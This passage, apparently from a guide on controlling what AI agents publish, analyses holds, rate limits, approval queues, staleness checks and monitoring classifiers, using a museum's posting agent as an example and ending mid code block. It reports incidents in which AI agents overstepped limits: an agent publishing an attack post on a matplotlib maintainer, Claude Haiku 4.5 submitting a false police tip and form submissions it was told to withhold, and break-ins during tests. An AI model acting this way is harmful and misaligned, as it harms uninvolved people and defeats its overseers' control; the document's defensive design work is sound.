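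Patil and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can unsend an email after some time has passed. For actions like this, they propose "damage confinement", which means limiting the agent's permissions. A user might let it read emails but not send them. The GoEx prototype chooses credentials by searching the user's request for the name of a service, so a request to send a Slack message gives the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank account. The agent could still send the wrong Slack message. The paper describes the design but reports no tests of how well it works.

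Staff can judge a post before it is published by reading the finished text in the queue.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back actions that cannot be undone. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them later, but it holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. It sends the email once the whole task is complete and no earlier work can still affect the same reservations. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the others and discards the email.

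The researchers tested this with 500 messages that should not have gone out, 100 for each of five causes: a failed step, an abandoned alternative plan, outdated information, a veto by another check and a timeout.

| Method | Wrong messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Reversing completed steps | 400 |
| Returning to a saved state and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix, with the message misclassified so that the gate ignores it | 300 |
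| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also sent all 500 messages that should have gone out, so Atomix did not get its result by blocking everything. Two other methods also sent no wrong messages once the researchers had written code to make them withhold email. The test therefore supports withholding in general more than Atomix in particular. Atomix's advantage was needing less code, about 17 lines per tool compared with 30 and 50 for the other two.

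In a separate test in which 30% of an agent's actions failed, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and returning to a saved state completed 16. Although the completion rates were similar, withholding avoided a problem they don't measure. An agent that returned to a saved state could send the same email again when it retried a step.

All 500 trials included a signal that the task had gone wrong. If the museum's agent misreads the calendar but finishes its task without an error, Atomix does not hold the post back by default. It judges content only if an operator adds an optional check. Atomix also has no minimum wait, so a person may have no time to object.

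*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar queue but also examines how the agent produced each message. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message. Cordon records that the message derives from the logs, so it can block the message even if the summary doesn't contain the key.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods based on existing defenses prevented 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45 in time. Two of the five kinds of risk involved secrets leaving the system, and the other three involved changing or deleting files. The workflows were built around the same rules that Cordon enforces, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle faults that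 the rules don't cover.

Tracking sources could help protect the museum's wifi password, "sunflowers". If staff marked the calendar notes as private, the gate could block a post that copied the password from them but allow one about Van Gogh's paintings. However, the gate would need access to everything the agent reads. If the agent read the private notes and the opening hours together, the gate might treat every resulting post as derived from the notes.

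### How many faulty posts get out

The museum's gate uses a simpler rule than Atomix or Cordon do. It treats a post as safe if nobody objects within 30 minutes. The protection this gives depends on the detection time *T*.

Suppose the first faulty post enters the hold at time zero. At time *T*, someone stops the agent and cancels everything in the queue.

1. A post appears *D* hours after the gate accepts it.
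2. By time *T*, the gate has therefore published only the posts it accepted up to time *T* − *D*.
3. If *T* is less than *D*, there are no such posts, and nothing faulty appears.
4. Otherwise, the token bucket allows at most *b* + *r*(*T* − *D*) of them.

With the museum's settings, the maximum numbers are:

| Time until the stop | Without a hold | With a 30-minute hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 | 0 |
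| 29 minutes | 5 | 0 |
| 31 minutes | 6 | 5 |
| 3 hours | 11 | 10 |
| 63 hours (a weekend) | 131 | 130 |

The hold is very effective for 30 minutes and then nearly useless. After that, it reduces the number of published posts by at most *rD*, which is one post at the museum, however long the fault continues. The change at 30 minutes is abrupt because the agent used its whole burst at the start. When it attempts a post every 36 seconds, the first five appear between 30 minutes and about 32 and a half minutes after the fault begins.

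The stop must also clear the queue. If staff switch off the agent after 20 minutes but leave the queue running, the first false post appears ten minutes later and the other four soon follow. Clearing the queue may also remove a few correct posts, but staff can resubmit them.

A longer hold helps mainly with faults that someone would catch in the extra time. Doubling it to an hour would prevent all the damage from any fault caught between 30 and 60 minutes. For a fault caught later, it would stop just one more post. Every correct post would also appear half an hour later, which matters for an announcement about today's events.

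The bound treats *T* as fixed, but a hold can make *T* longer. If staff learn of faults only from complaints, nobody can complain until the first false post appears. Suppose a complaint leads to a stop two and a half hours after that post appears. With the hold, *T* is three hours, by which time 10 false posts are public, and the stop cancels the one still waiting. Without the hold, the stop would come half an hour earlier, also after 10 false posts, so the hold does not reduce the number published.

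### Reading the queue

A hold therefore needs a person or program to read posts before they appear. The alarm at the tenth refusal can partly meet this need because it goes off while all of a runaway agent's posts are still in the hold, but it can't catch an agent that stays within the rate limit.

To see every post in time, staff would have to check the queue more often than every 30 minutes, day and night. A notification for each new post would be easier, since there are normally only 12 a day. The gate could also pause the 30-minute delay when nobody is on duty. If staff start work at nine, a post accepted at six in the evening would then appear at half past nine the next morning. That would suit a post about an exhibition, but a notice about a concert on the evening of acceptance would appear too late.

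Two studies of human users give some idea of what a delay before publication can achieve. *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, a pilot study by Wang, Leon and colleagues, tested a browser add-on for Facebook users. One version waited ten seconds after the user clicked "Post" before publishing. During the countdown, the user could cancel the post, edit it or click "Post now" to skip the wait. Each of the 21 participants tried one of three designs, and the researchers made no causal claims.

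Wang, Leon and colleagues (2014), in *A field trial of privacy nudges for facebook*, then followed 28 users for six weeks. Participants found the delay both helpful and annoying. Cranor, who worked on both studies, reports in *Conducting Usable Security Studies* that the sample was still too small to easily measure a significant change in behavior. Cranor also notes that posts people regret are fairly rare and that it is hard to tell whether a delay prevented one.

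A ten-second delay can give an angry person time to reconsider, but it won't improve a language model's post unless new information arrives or another reader looks at it. The museum will also share a problem with the trial. If bad posts are rare, a month without incident doesn't prove that anyone would have caught one. Staff could test this by queuing an obviously false post, marked so that the gate can never publish it, and timing how long it takes someone to cancel it.

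*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) studies a much larger system, FlaggedRevs, in 17 of the 24 language editions of Wikipedia that introduced it. The software holds edits by newcomers and people without accounts until a trusted volunteer reviews them, and readers see the last approved version in the meantime. Because FlaggedRevs requires approval, held edits are not published automatically after a set time.

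The researchers compared the 12 months before each introduction with the 12 months after. They counted publicly visible edits that editors later reversed, since reversal is a common sign of poor quality. For people without accounts, the monthly number fell by 1.78 standard deviations. Delayed publication nearly guarantees such a drop, because readers never see an edit that a reviewer rejects first. The quality of what people submitted did not measurably change. There was some evidence that people without accounts contributed less, and newcomers became very slightly less likely to return.

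The study had no comparison group of Wikipedias without the software, and its findings about discouraged contributors don't apply to an agent, but its waiting times are more useful. Half of the edits by people without accounts waited two hours or more on German Wikipedia, which had 19,994 reviewers, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had 2,422. If these editions had used a 30-minute hold instead of approval, at least half of these edits would have appeared before anyone reviewed them. Reviewers might have worked faster with a deadline, but the museum has far fewer people than either Wikipedia.

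Reviewers also faced a sudden backlog when FlaggedRevs was introduced, because they had to check old edits as well as new ones. Tran and colleagues found a spike in rejected edits that month. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has paused new installations since 2017 because of technical problems and the cost of staff to configure and maintain the system.

### Posts that go stale while they wait

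A correct post can become false during the hold. An expiry time lets the gate cancel a notice that goes out of date before publication. The agent can avoid some of these cases by writing "closes at five" instead of "closes in one hour".

The calendar can also change during the hold. The second check could look for any change to the calendar entry or test whether the facts in the post are still true. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares these two approaches for agents that manage computer systems. The researchers used 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, and changed the data just before each action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless.

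| Check | Unsafe actions, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check first, then act in a separate step | 45.5% | 0% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% |
| Has this record changed? | 0% | 80% |
| Do the listed conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% |

The check blocked 80% of the harmless changes because it blocks every change to the record, and the researchers built the test so that four in five harmless changes affected the record. At the museum, the figure would depend on how often staff edit calendar entries for trivial reasons, such as correcting a spelling mistake.

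Testing conditions looks clearly better than checking for changes to the record only when someone has listed the hazards in advance. Zheng and colleagues tried five unlisted hazards, including an expired approval. The condition check missed all five, while the check for changes to the record caught three and missed the other two because the relevant change was stored elsewhere.

The museum could face the same problem. Suppose its conditions cover the date, time and place of a talk but not whether tickets are still available. If the talk sells out during the hold, the condition check would still allow a post inviting people to book. A check for changes to the calendar entry would catch the sell-out if staff had recorded it there, but not if it appeared only in the ticket system. The museum could combine the two checks. If a listed condition failed, the gate would cancel the post. If the entry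 had changed in some other way, the gate would restart the hold and notify staff.

Checking and then acting in a separate step was as bad as not checking at all in this test, because the researchers placed each change exactly between the two steps. When changes came at random times, this method produced unsafe results in at most 0.2% of attempts. A database can avoid the gap by checking and acting in one step, but the museum's gate reads its own calendar and then posts to somebody else's platform, so it can only keep the gap short by running the second check immediately before sending.

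The gate also needs its own record of which version of the calendar entry it checked the post against. When the researchers relied on the version number the agent supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions, because models sometimes gave the wrong number. No decisions led to unsafe actions when the software kept the number itself.

The information an agent gets after a rejection also affects whether it tries again. When no retry was safe, agents that were told only that the version had changed, and that saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, retried 48.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and its current value. The museum's gate should therefore report that the talk has moved to eight o'clock, not just that the calendar has changed. This part of the test used small models, so stronger agents may respond better to a vague message.

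### Late cancellations and outages

If a staff member clicks "Cancel" just as the 30 minutes end, the cancellation and the release may both read the post's state as "held" before either changes it. The screen can then show the post as cancelled while the gate publishes it.

The gate can prevent this by changing the state in one atomic step that succeeds only if the post is still held. If the cancellation comes too late, the screen must show this so that the person knows to delete or correct the post. The same step can cancel the whole queue in an emergency. If the gate sends one post at a time, at most one can be in transit when the queue is cancelled.

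If an outage makes the platform unavailable for eight hours while the gate keeps accepting posts, a faulty agent could build up 5 + 2 × 8 = 21 overdue posts, which could all appear at once when the platform recovers. The rate limit doesn't prevent this because the gate counts posts when it accepts them, and an outage delays some posts more than others.

A second token bucket at the point of release would spread out the backlog. With the museum's settings, five posts would appear immediately and the other 16 over the next eight hours, with new posts waiting behind them. The gate should therefore discard expired posts first. It should also restart the hold for the rest, since staff may not have been able to see or cancel anything during the outage.

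Chen and colleagues take a cautious approach to crashes. When Cordon restarts, unsent messages stay pending. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it marks the case for review. A museum that did the same would occasionally lose a post, but it wouldn't publish a day's worth of old notices in one minute.

### Alerts that cannot wait

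If a burst pipe forces the museum to close in 20 minutes, a notice held for 30 minutes will go out too late. Staff need a way to publish such notices themselves, with their own allowance and no hold. The Facebook add-on had a "Post now" button that let users skip the delay. The agent should not have this option, because a faulty agent could mark every post as urgent.

If the agent has to send alerts when nobody is at work, the museum can limit their content. Staff could write a few notices in advance, such as "The museum is closed because of an emergency", and let the agent choose one. The gate could publish a notice immediately if a separate source, such as the building's alarm system, confirms the emergency.

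A limit of one urgent notice, with a new token every 24 hours, would keep the damage small if that source also failed. It would add at most 1 + *T*/24 posts to the bound, with *T* in hours. A fault that staff stop after 20 minutes could then publish one false emergency notice instead of none, and even one could turn visitors away for the rest of the day. The museum would have to decide whether the agent is likely to face real emergencies alone often enough to justify that risk.

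## Do the controls together bound the damage?

The museum can calculate the most posts its gate will publish before someone stops a faulty agent. That is not yet a limit on harm, because one post can do far more damage than another. An operator could get from posts to harm with five premises:

1. Every message passes the gate.
2. No single message does more than a fixed amount of harm, *h*.
3. Harms add up and do not compound.
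4. Someone or something notices a fault and reacts within a known time *T*.
5. The stop works. The agent can publish nothing more, and the gate cancels every message still in the hold.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose an operator runs *k* accounts, each with its own token bucket, and the same fault affects all of them from time zero. When *T* exceeds *D*, the rate limit and the hold let each account publish at most *b* + *r*(*T* − *D*) messages. If each message causes at most *h* harm and the harms add up, the total harm is at most *h* × *k* × (*b* + *r*(*T* − *D*)). When *T* is shorter than *D*, the harm is zero.

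Suppose the museum estimates that a false closing notice turns away at most 40 visitors. If staff stop the fault after three hours, the gate has published at most 10 notices, so the bound is 400 lost visits. Three accounts with separate buckets would raise the bound to 1,200, while a shared bucket would keep it at 400. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the tenth notice mostly reaches people who had already decided to stay at home.

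| Part of the formula | Premise it needs | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | No message does more than *h* | One message can exceed the whole bound |
| Multiplying *h* by the number of messages | Harms do not compound | The total can exceed the sum |
| *k*, *b* and *r* | Every message passes the gate | Nothing limits the messages that bypass it |
| *T* | Someone reacts within a known time | The number of messages has no known maximum |
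| Subtracting *D* | The stop clears the hold | Waiting messages still appear, up to *b* + *rT* per account |

The duplicate and format checks do not appear in the formula because a bound has to cover the worst fault, in which every message is new and well-formed and so passes both checks. The format check can still lower *h*, for example by allowing links only to listed sites.

If staff stop the agent within the cancel window, nothing appears, so the result doesn't depend on *h* or on whether harms add up. For an account that could do great damage with one post, catching faults during the hold therefore matters more than lowering the rate limit.

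### The false Associated Press tweet

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to post a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. Virtually all US markets fell within three minutes, according to a Reuters report in Business Insurance, *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The Dow Jones index lost about 143 points, or 1% (MPR News, *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account*, 2013). AP issued a denial at 1:12, quoted in its own story in The Washington Times (2013), and prices soon recovered.

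The attack casts doubt on the assumption that every message passes through the gate. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that someone had tried to trick AP staff into revealing passwords shortly before the attack, and that the false message never appeared on the agency's news wire. The hackers evidently posted directly from the Twitter account, so a gate in AP's offices would not have received the message.

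If only the gate holds the password, attackers have fewer people to trick. An operator can also detect posts that bypassed the gate by comparing the public account with the gate's records every minute and looking for posts with no matching record. This works only for accounts the operator knows about. It would not have found the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which left no trace on any Anthropic account.

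The tweet is a bigger problem for the premise about *h*. Any usable rate limit allows one message. AP denied the story after only five minutes, but the market had already reacted. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes, by which time users had shared the message about 4,000 times.

KQED cites a Reuters estimate that companies in the S&P 500 index lost $136.5 billion in value. A rough calculation in MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) puts the fall at $180 billion for all US companies and the recovery time at seven minutes. Neither figure measures harm directly, because investors who held their shares throughout lost nothing, and those who sold at the bottom lost money to the buyers.

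The harm was smaller than those sums, but AP could hardly have estimated it in advance. It depended on the account's nearly two million followers and on trading programs that reacted to the news. The same sentence on the museum's account would probably have moved no prices. An operator has to estimate *h* for a particular account and audience, starting from the worst message that account could send.

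### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

An ordinary account with a small audience can also do serious harm with one message. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh closed a change to matplotlib proposed by the agent MJ Rathbun, which then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of "gatekeeping". In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had not read the post before publication. The operator said the agent kept a blog so that they could read about its work there instead of receiving messages. When the agent did report a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

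A rate limit would have made no difference to a single post. A hold of 30 minutes would probably have passed without anyone looking.

Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply, and thought most people would have found the attack harder to handle. An earlier post on The Shamblog explains that Shambaugh already knew an agent had written the attack, so it did not suggest an obsessive person who might turn violent. Someone who knew less about agents could have been frightened. The harm from one message also depends on who it is about, which the operator may not know when choosing *h*.

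It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it wrote the post without direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* is more skeptical and points to a template on the blog that looks like an instruction to present routine work as a source of insights. If the operator wanted the attack, neither a hold nor an approval step would have prevented it, because the operator would have let the post through. The five premises are about faults, so they don't protect against an operator who intends the harm.

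The best way to defend a fixed *h* is to restrict what the agent can write. If the museum's agent only picks an event and a type of notice, and the gate writes the text from the calendar, the agent cannot attack anyone, and the worst post is a wrong or untimely notice. Rathbun's operator could not have used this design, because that agent's job was to discuss code with strangers in its own words.

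### Replies that provoke replies

Rathbun's operator had told the agent to set up regular checks for mentions of itself on GitHub and to respond to any it found. Each response can lead to another mention, and a gate limits only what the agent posts.

Suppose each message prompts *m* further messages on average. One message then leads to 1 + *m* + *m*² + … messages, counting itself. If *m* is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − *m*), which is 2 messages when *m* is 0.5 and 10 when *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the exchange continues until people lose interest or someone switches the programs off.

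If *m* is below 1, an operator who knew its value could keep the bound by replacing *h* with *h*/(1 − *m*). But *m* is probably highest for the messages that cause the most offense.

Harm can also spread through people who never reply. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes how the technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article containing quotes that an AI tool had made up, then withdrew the article. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and say specifically why it had been withdrawn, because some readers had concluded that the original story was false. The agent's one post had led to a second false publication and then to a misunderstanding about the correction.

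An operator could define *h* to include everything that follows from a message, such as the 4,000 shares of the AP tweet. The total harm would then be closer to the sum of the harms of separate messages, but *h* would be nearly as hard to estimate as the total.

Even that definition would not cover cases where one message increases the harm done by another. In the AI Village, the agents treated a charity's reply to one email as "social proof" for later ones. At the museum, ten false closing notices could lead visitors to ignore a true eleventh one.

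The museum can break the loop without measuring *m*. Besides capping replies, its gate could send every message about the agent to staff. The agent could then answer questions about tickets but could not argue with its critics. Other people could still argue about the agent among themselves.

### Seventy-two days to find one tip

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted its false tip to the Philadelphia police site at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. The tip claimed a sighting, but the page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes a statement in which the department called the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable".

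If detection takes 72 days, the museum's settings limit one account to 5 + 2 × 1,727.5 = 3,460 posts, which few operators would find reassuring.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. That seems right for the tip, but only because the site's spam filter caught it. The police were unaware of the tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so they could not complain. An operator who waits for complaints will not learn of messages that nobody has recognized as false.

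A deliberate search can miss faults too. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, and that in August the company found a further incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as severe.

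Although these incidents were break-ins rather than posts, they show why past detection times are a poor guide to *T*. An average of those times omits the faults nobody has found, which have lasted longest.

One remedy is to detect faults before they take effect. Anthropic now uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to watch for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *T* is close to zero for the faults the classifier recognizes, but the classifier does nothing to limit *T* for other faults.

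The museum could instead set *T* directly by letting the gate publish only while it has permission from staff, which expires after 24 hours. Each morning, someone reads the posts published since the last renewal and renews the permission if they are correct. If nobody renews it, the gate stops publishing. If the reader always spots a fault, *T* is at most 24 hours and at most 52 faulty posts are published.

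Real readers sometimes miss faults. If they miss a fault one time in five, and each reading is independent, the fault has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of getting past three readings. The museum could then be more than 99% confident of publishing at most 148 faulty posts. But the readings are unlikely to be independent, because a wrong date that looks plausible at one reading will look plausible at the next. The museum's account would also post nothing over any weekend when nobody came in to read.

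### A stop that nobody uses

Rathbun's operator learned of the angry reaction from the agent, told it to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the post. In six days, an agent with the museum's settings could publish 292 posts. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it.

Shambaugh could not stop the agent either. Nobody had claimed responsibility for it while it was still active on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. Shambaugh could ask for a shutdown only after the operator came forward, and the agent's account then became inactive.

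Instructions to stop are unreliable in a different way. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. Search Engine Journal reports that it submitted several because it expected one more confirmation page. Stopping in time depended on the agent correctly predicting how someone else's website worked.

A stop in the gate works without the agent's cooperation, and staff can test it monthly with a harmless post. Making the stop automatic after a set number of refusals also avoids delay from human hesitation, but a single well-formed attack causes no refusals, so it would not trigger the stop.

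The museum could also let outsiders block some posts. It could list an address for complaints on the account's profile, and a complaint could make the gate block every post that names the person who complained, pending staff review. Letting a complaint halt the whole account would be simpler, but then anyone who disliked the museum could stop it from posting.

### Sending the riskiest messages to approval

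The main response to all these cases is to let the agent post routine messages automatically and send dangerous ones to a person for review. The obvious candidates for review are messages that name a private person, messages to a new recipient and messages to an authority such as the police.

Requiring approval works like a hold that never expires. *T* cannot exceed it, so messages that need approval add nothing to the bound unless a person wrongly approves one. The *h* in the formula then has to cover only what the agent can still publish alone. At the museum, that might be a false closing notice that leads to 40 lost visits, but no longer an accusation of theft against a named visitor.

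All of this assumes that the gate can recognize the three classes. New recipients are the easiest, because the gate only has to look up the address in its record of past contacts. This check would have caught the email to Rob Pike, and the AI Village now has a similar one. Its mistakes are mostly harmless, such as delaying a reply to a known journalist who has changed address. But it would have missed Rathbun's blog post, because a post has no recipient and Rathbun posted the link under a proposal where it was already talking with the maintainers.

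Messages to authorities are harder to identify by recipient. A rule could flag web addresses that end in .gov, but it would have missed the tip, which went to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. Anthropic's test used randomly selected pages, so nobody could have listed the relevant sites beforehand. A rule based on the action would have worked better. Software that controls the agent's browser can usually detect when a page is about to submit a form, and it could hold every submission for approval.

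References to people are the hardest to filter. Rathbun's post gave Shambaugh's full name and GitHub username, which a simple filter could have found, but the phrase "the volunteer who closed my request" would have identified the same person without a name for the filter to match.

It is also not always clear who counts as a private person. Shambaugh is a volunteer, but matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, according to the passage quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The museum can avoid that question by allowing only names that appear in its calendar and sending all others for approval. It would still need a way to tell that "Rose Marsh" is a person and "Rose Garden" is not.

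Even a good filter can fail if the agent gets several attempts. If the filter catches 95% of the posts it should and the agent rewords an accusation ten times, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the attempts are independent. The gate should therefore return only "queued", whether the post is in the hold or waiting for approval, so that the agent has no reason to try another wording.

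It is safer to list what may go out automatically and send everything else to a person for approval. At the museum, perhaps 10 of the 12 daily posts would contain only facts from the calendar, so a person would read the other two. With an agent like Rathbun, the operator would be back to reviewing nearly every message.

### Eight incidents and five controls

The table gives untested judgements of what each control would have done in eight incidents. They assume that every message had to go through a gate with the museum's settings, that all of an operator's agents shared one bucket, and that someone read the queue within 30 minutes. The last column covers only the three classes above and assumes that the gate recognized them.

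| Incident | Rate limit | Duplicate check | Format check | Hold with a reader | Approval for the three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village emails to charities and journalists | Reduced | Reduced | Nothing | Reduced | Stopped |
| Email to Rob Pike | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Stopped | Stopped |
| Tay's repeated tweet | Reduced | Reduced to one copy | Nothing | Stopped | Nothing |
| Quakebot's 1925 earthquake | Nothing | Nothing | Stopped by a date rule | Stopped | Nothing |
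| AP tweet | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Stopped | Nothing |
| CrimeRadar's false shooting | Nothing | Nothing | Stopped by a place rule | Stopped | Nothing |
| Matplotlib post | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Stopped | Stopped |
| Philadelphia tip | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Stopped | Stopped |

CrimeRadar, an app that uses AI to turn police radio traffic into alerts, falsely told users in December 2025 that someone had shot a teenager in downtown Columbia, Missouri. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025) reports that the alert cited dispatches from three counties, none of which covers Columbia, and also mentioned a "Genevieve County", which does not exist in Missouri. Checking the alert against a list of counties would have caught both errors.

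The hold has the best column only on the assumption that someone reads the posts before they are published. Rathbun's operator was not reading posts in advance, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip. Without a reader, every entry in that column becomes "Nothing", except perhaps Tay's, where a count of refusals could have raised an alarm within seconds.

The rate limit looks weak partly because newspapers report the message that did harm but not the night when a limit cut 300 posts to 11. It is also the only one of these controls that caps the number of messages an unforeseen fault can produce.

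Approval and the mechanical checks mostly cover different incidents. Approval would have missed Tay, Quakebot and CrimeRadar, where a duplicate or format check would have helped. The exception is the AP tweet, which was well formed, named no private person and went to the account's usual followers, so only a person reading it before publication could have stopped it. A news agency cannot wait 30 minutes to report an explosion, but it could require a second editor to confirm such a report before it goes out. That requirement would not have stopped the hackers, who already had the account's password and could post without confirmation.

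## The person who sets the rules

Someone at the museum has to decide which posts need approval, how many to allow per hour and when the gate should switch the agent off. Under rule-setting, that person reads a post only when a rule sends it to them.

### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a machine. Dekker and Woods's *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) reproduces a later version of the list, from which this table takes six levels:

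| Level | What the machine does | At the museum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Staff write every post |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The agent drafts a post for staff to use or ignore |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Per-item review |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The hold |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The agent publishes a post and sends staff a copy |
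| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent posts and nobody can intervene |

Researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. The scale describes one decision at a time, but a person who sets rules chooses a level for each kind of post. The museum can put reminders about opening hours at level 6 and posts that name a visitor at level 5.

Management by exception predates computers. Dekker and Woods quote the management writer Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 advised managers to read only short summaries in which an assistant had already marked anything unusual. At the museum, the gate marks anything unusual instead of an assistant.

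### Experiments with consent and exception

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones with software set to automation level 1, 2, 4 or 6. The level 6 group did best on several measures, and its drones spent the least time waiting for the operator, but they also destroyed friendly targets more often. The level 4 group did worst. Its software predicted busy periods, which led operators to rearrange the whole schedule instead of dealing with the next task.

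With only three people at each level, one careless operator could change the result. The experiment also left out level 5, so it didn't directly compare consent with exception. Results from studies that did compare them are mixed. Ruff and colleagues found in 2002 that consent had clear advantages when one person supervised several simulated vehicles, while *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* reports no significant difference in an unmanned aircraft simulator.

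Dekker and Woods studied why exceptions are hard to manage. They gave air traffic controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers simulated incidents from a future system in which aircraft choose their own routes and controllers step in only when needed. A controller who intervened early had little evidence to justify it and took on extra work, while one who waited had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. Having a computer flag the exceptions didn't solve this, because its threshold typically triggered too early or too late.

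During the hold, the museum's staff can cancel a post on a weak suspicion, because they can resubmit it if it turns out to be fine.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them.

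The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully a person reviews posts. Suppose a museum employee reviews 1,000 posts, of which 20 are false. A careful reviewer might reject all 20 and ten good posts by mistake, while a careless one might reject 30 at random and catch, on average, fewer than one false post. Both would approve 97%. The rate does show that the reviewer had to answer about 32 requests that were harmless, or whose problems they missed, for each one they rejected.

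Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. Plans may be more interesting to read than a long series of commands, or they may be wrong more often.

Measuring attention requires planting a bad request and seeing who catches it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, which can approve or block commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

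Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that attention fades, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than a programmer working with their own files. Anthropic published the results to support making the classifier the default.

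The classifier blocked 937 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so for dangers this obvious, adding a tired human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the total only to 943.

Reading the museum's 12 posts a day is a different kind of work. The reader would need more than four days to see 50 posts and would know the museum well.

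### From approving to interrupting

Experienced Claude Code users interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They also let it act without any approval more often. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, citing the same study, reports that new users do this in about 20% of sessions and users with 750 sessions in over 40%.

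Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even they let about 91% of turns run without interruption. The longest turns also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, so one interruption may now cover much more work. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent anything.

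Interrupting an automated system works better for coding than for posting, because a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file. Without a hold before publication, the museum's staff would first see a post when it was already public and too late to interrupt.

Users also write rules to avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can run other commands.

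A museum employee who has approved ten posts naming artists might then set a rule allowing all names, and the next post could name a visitor. It is better to write a rule away from the approval queue, after checking what else it would let through. Anthropic's classifier mode ignores very broad permissions like this one for the same reason.

### Writing rules that software can check

"Be careful with money" is too vague for a program to enforce. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Their example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

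```
rule @inspect_transfer
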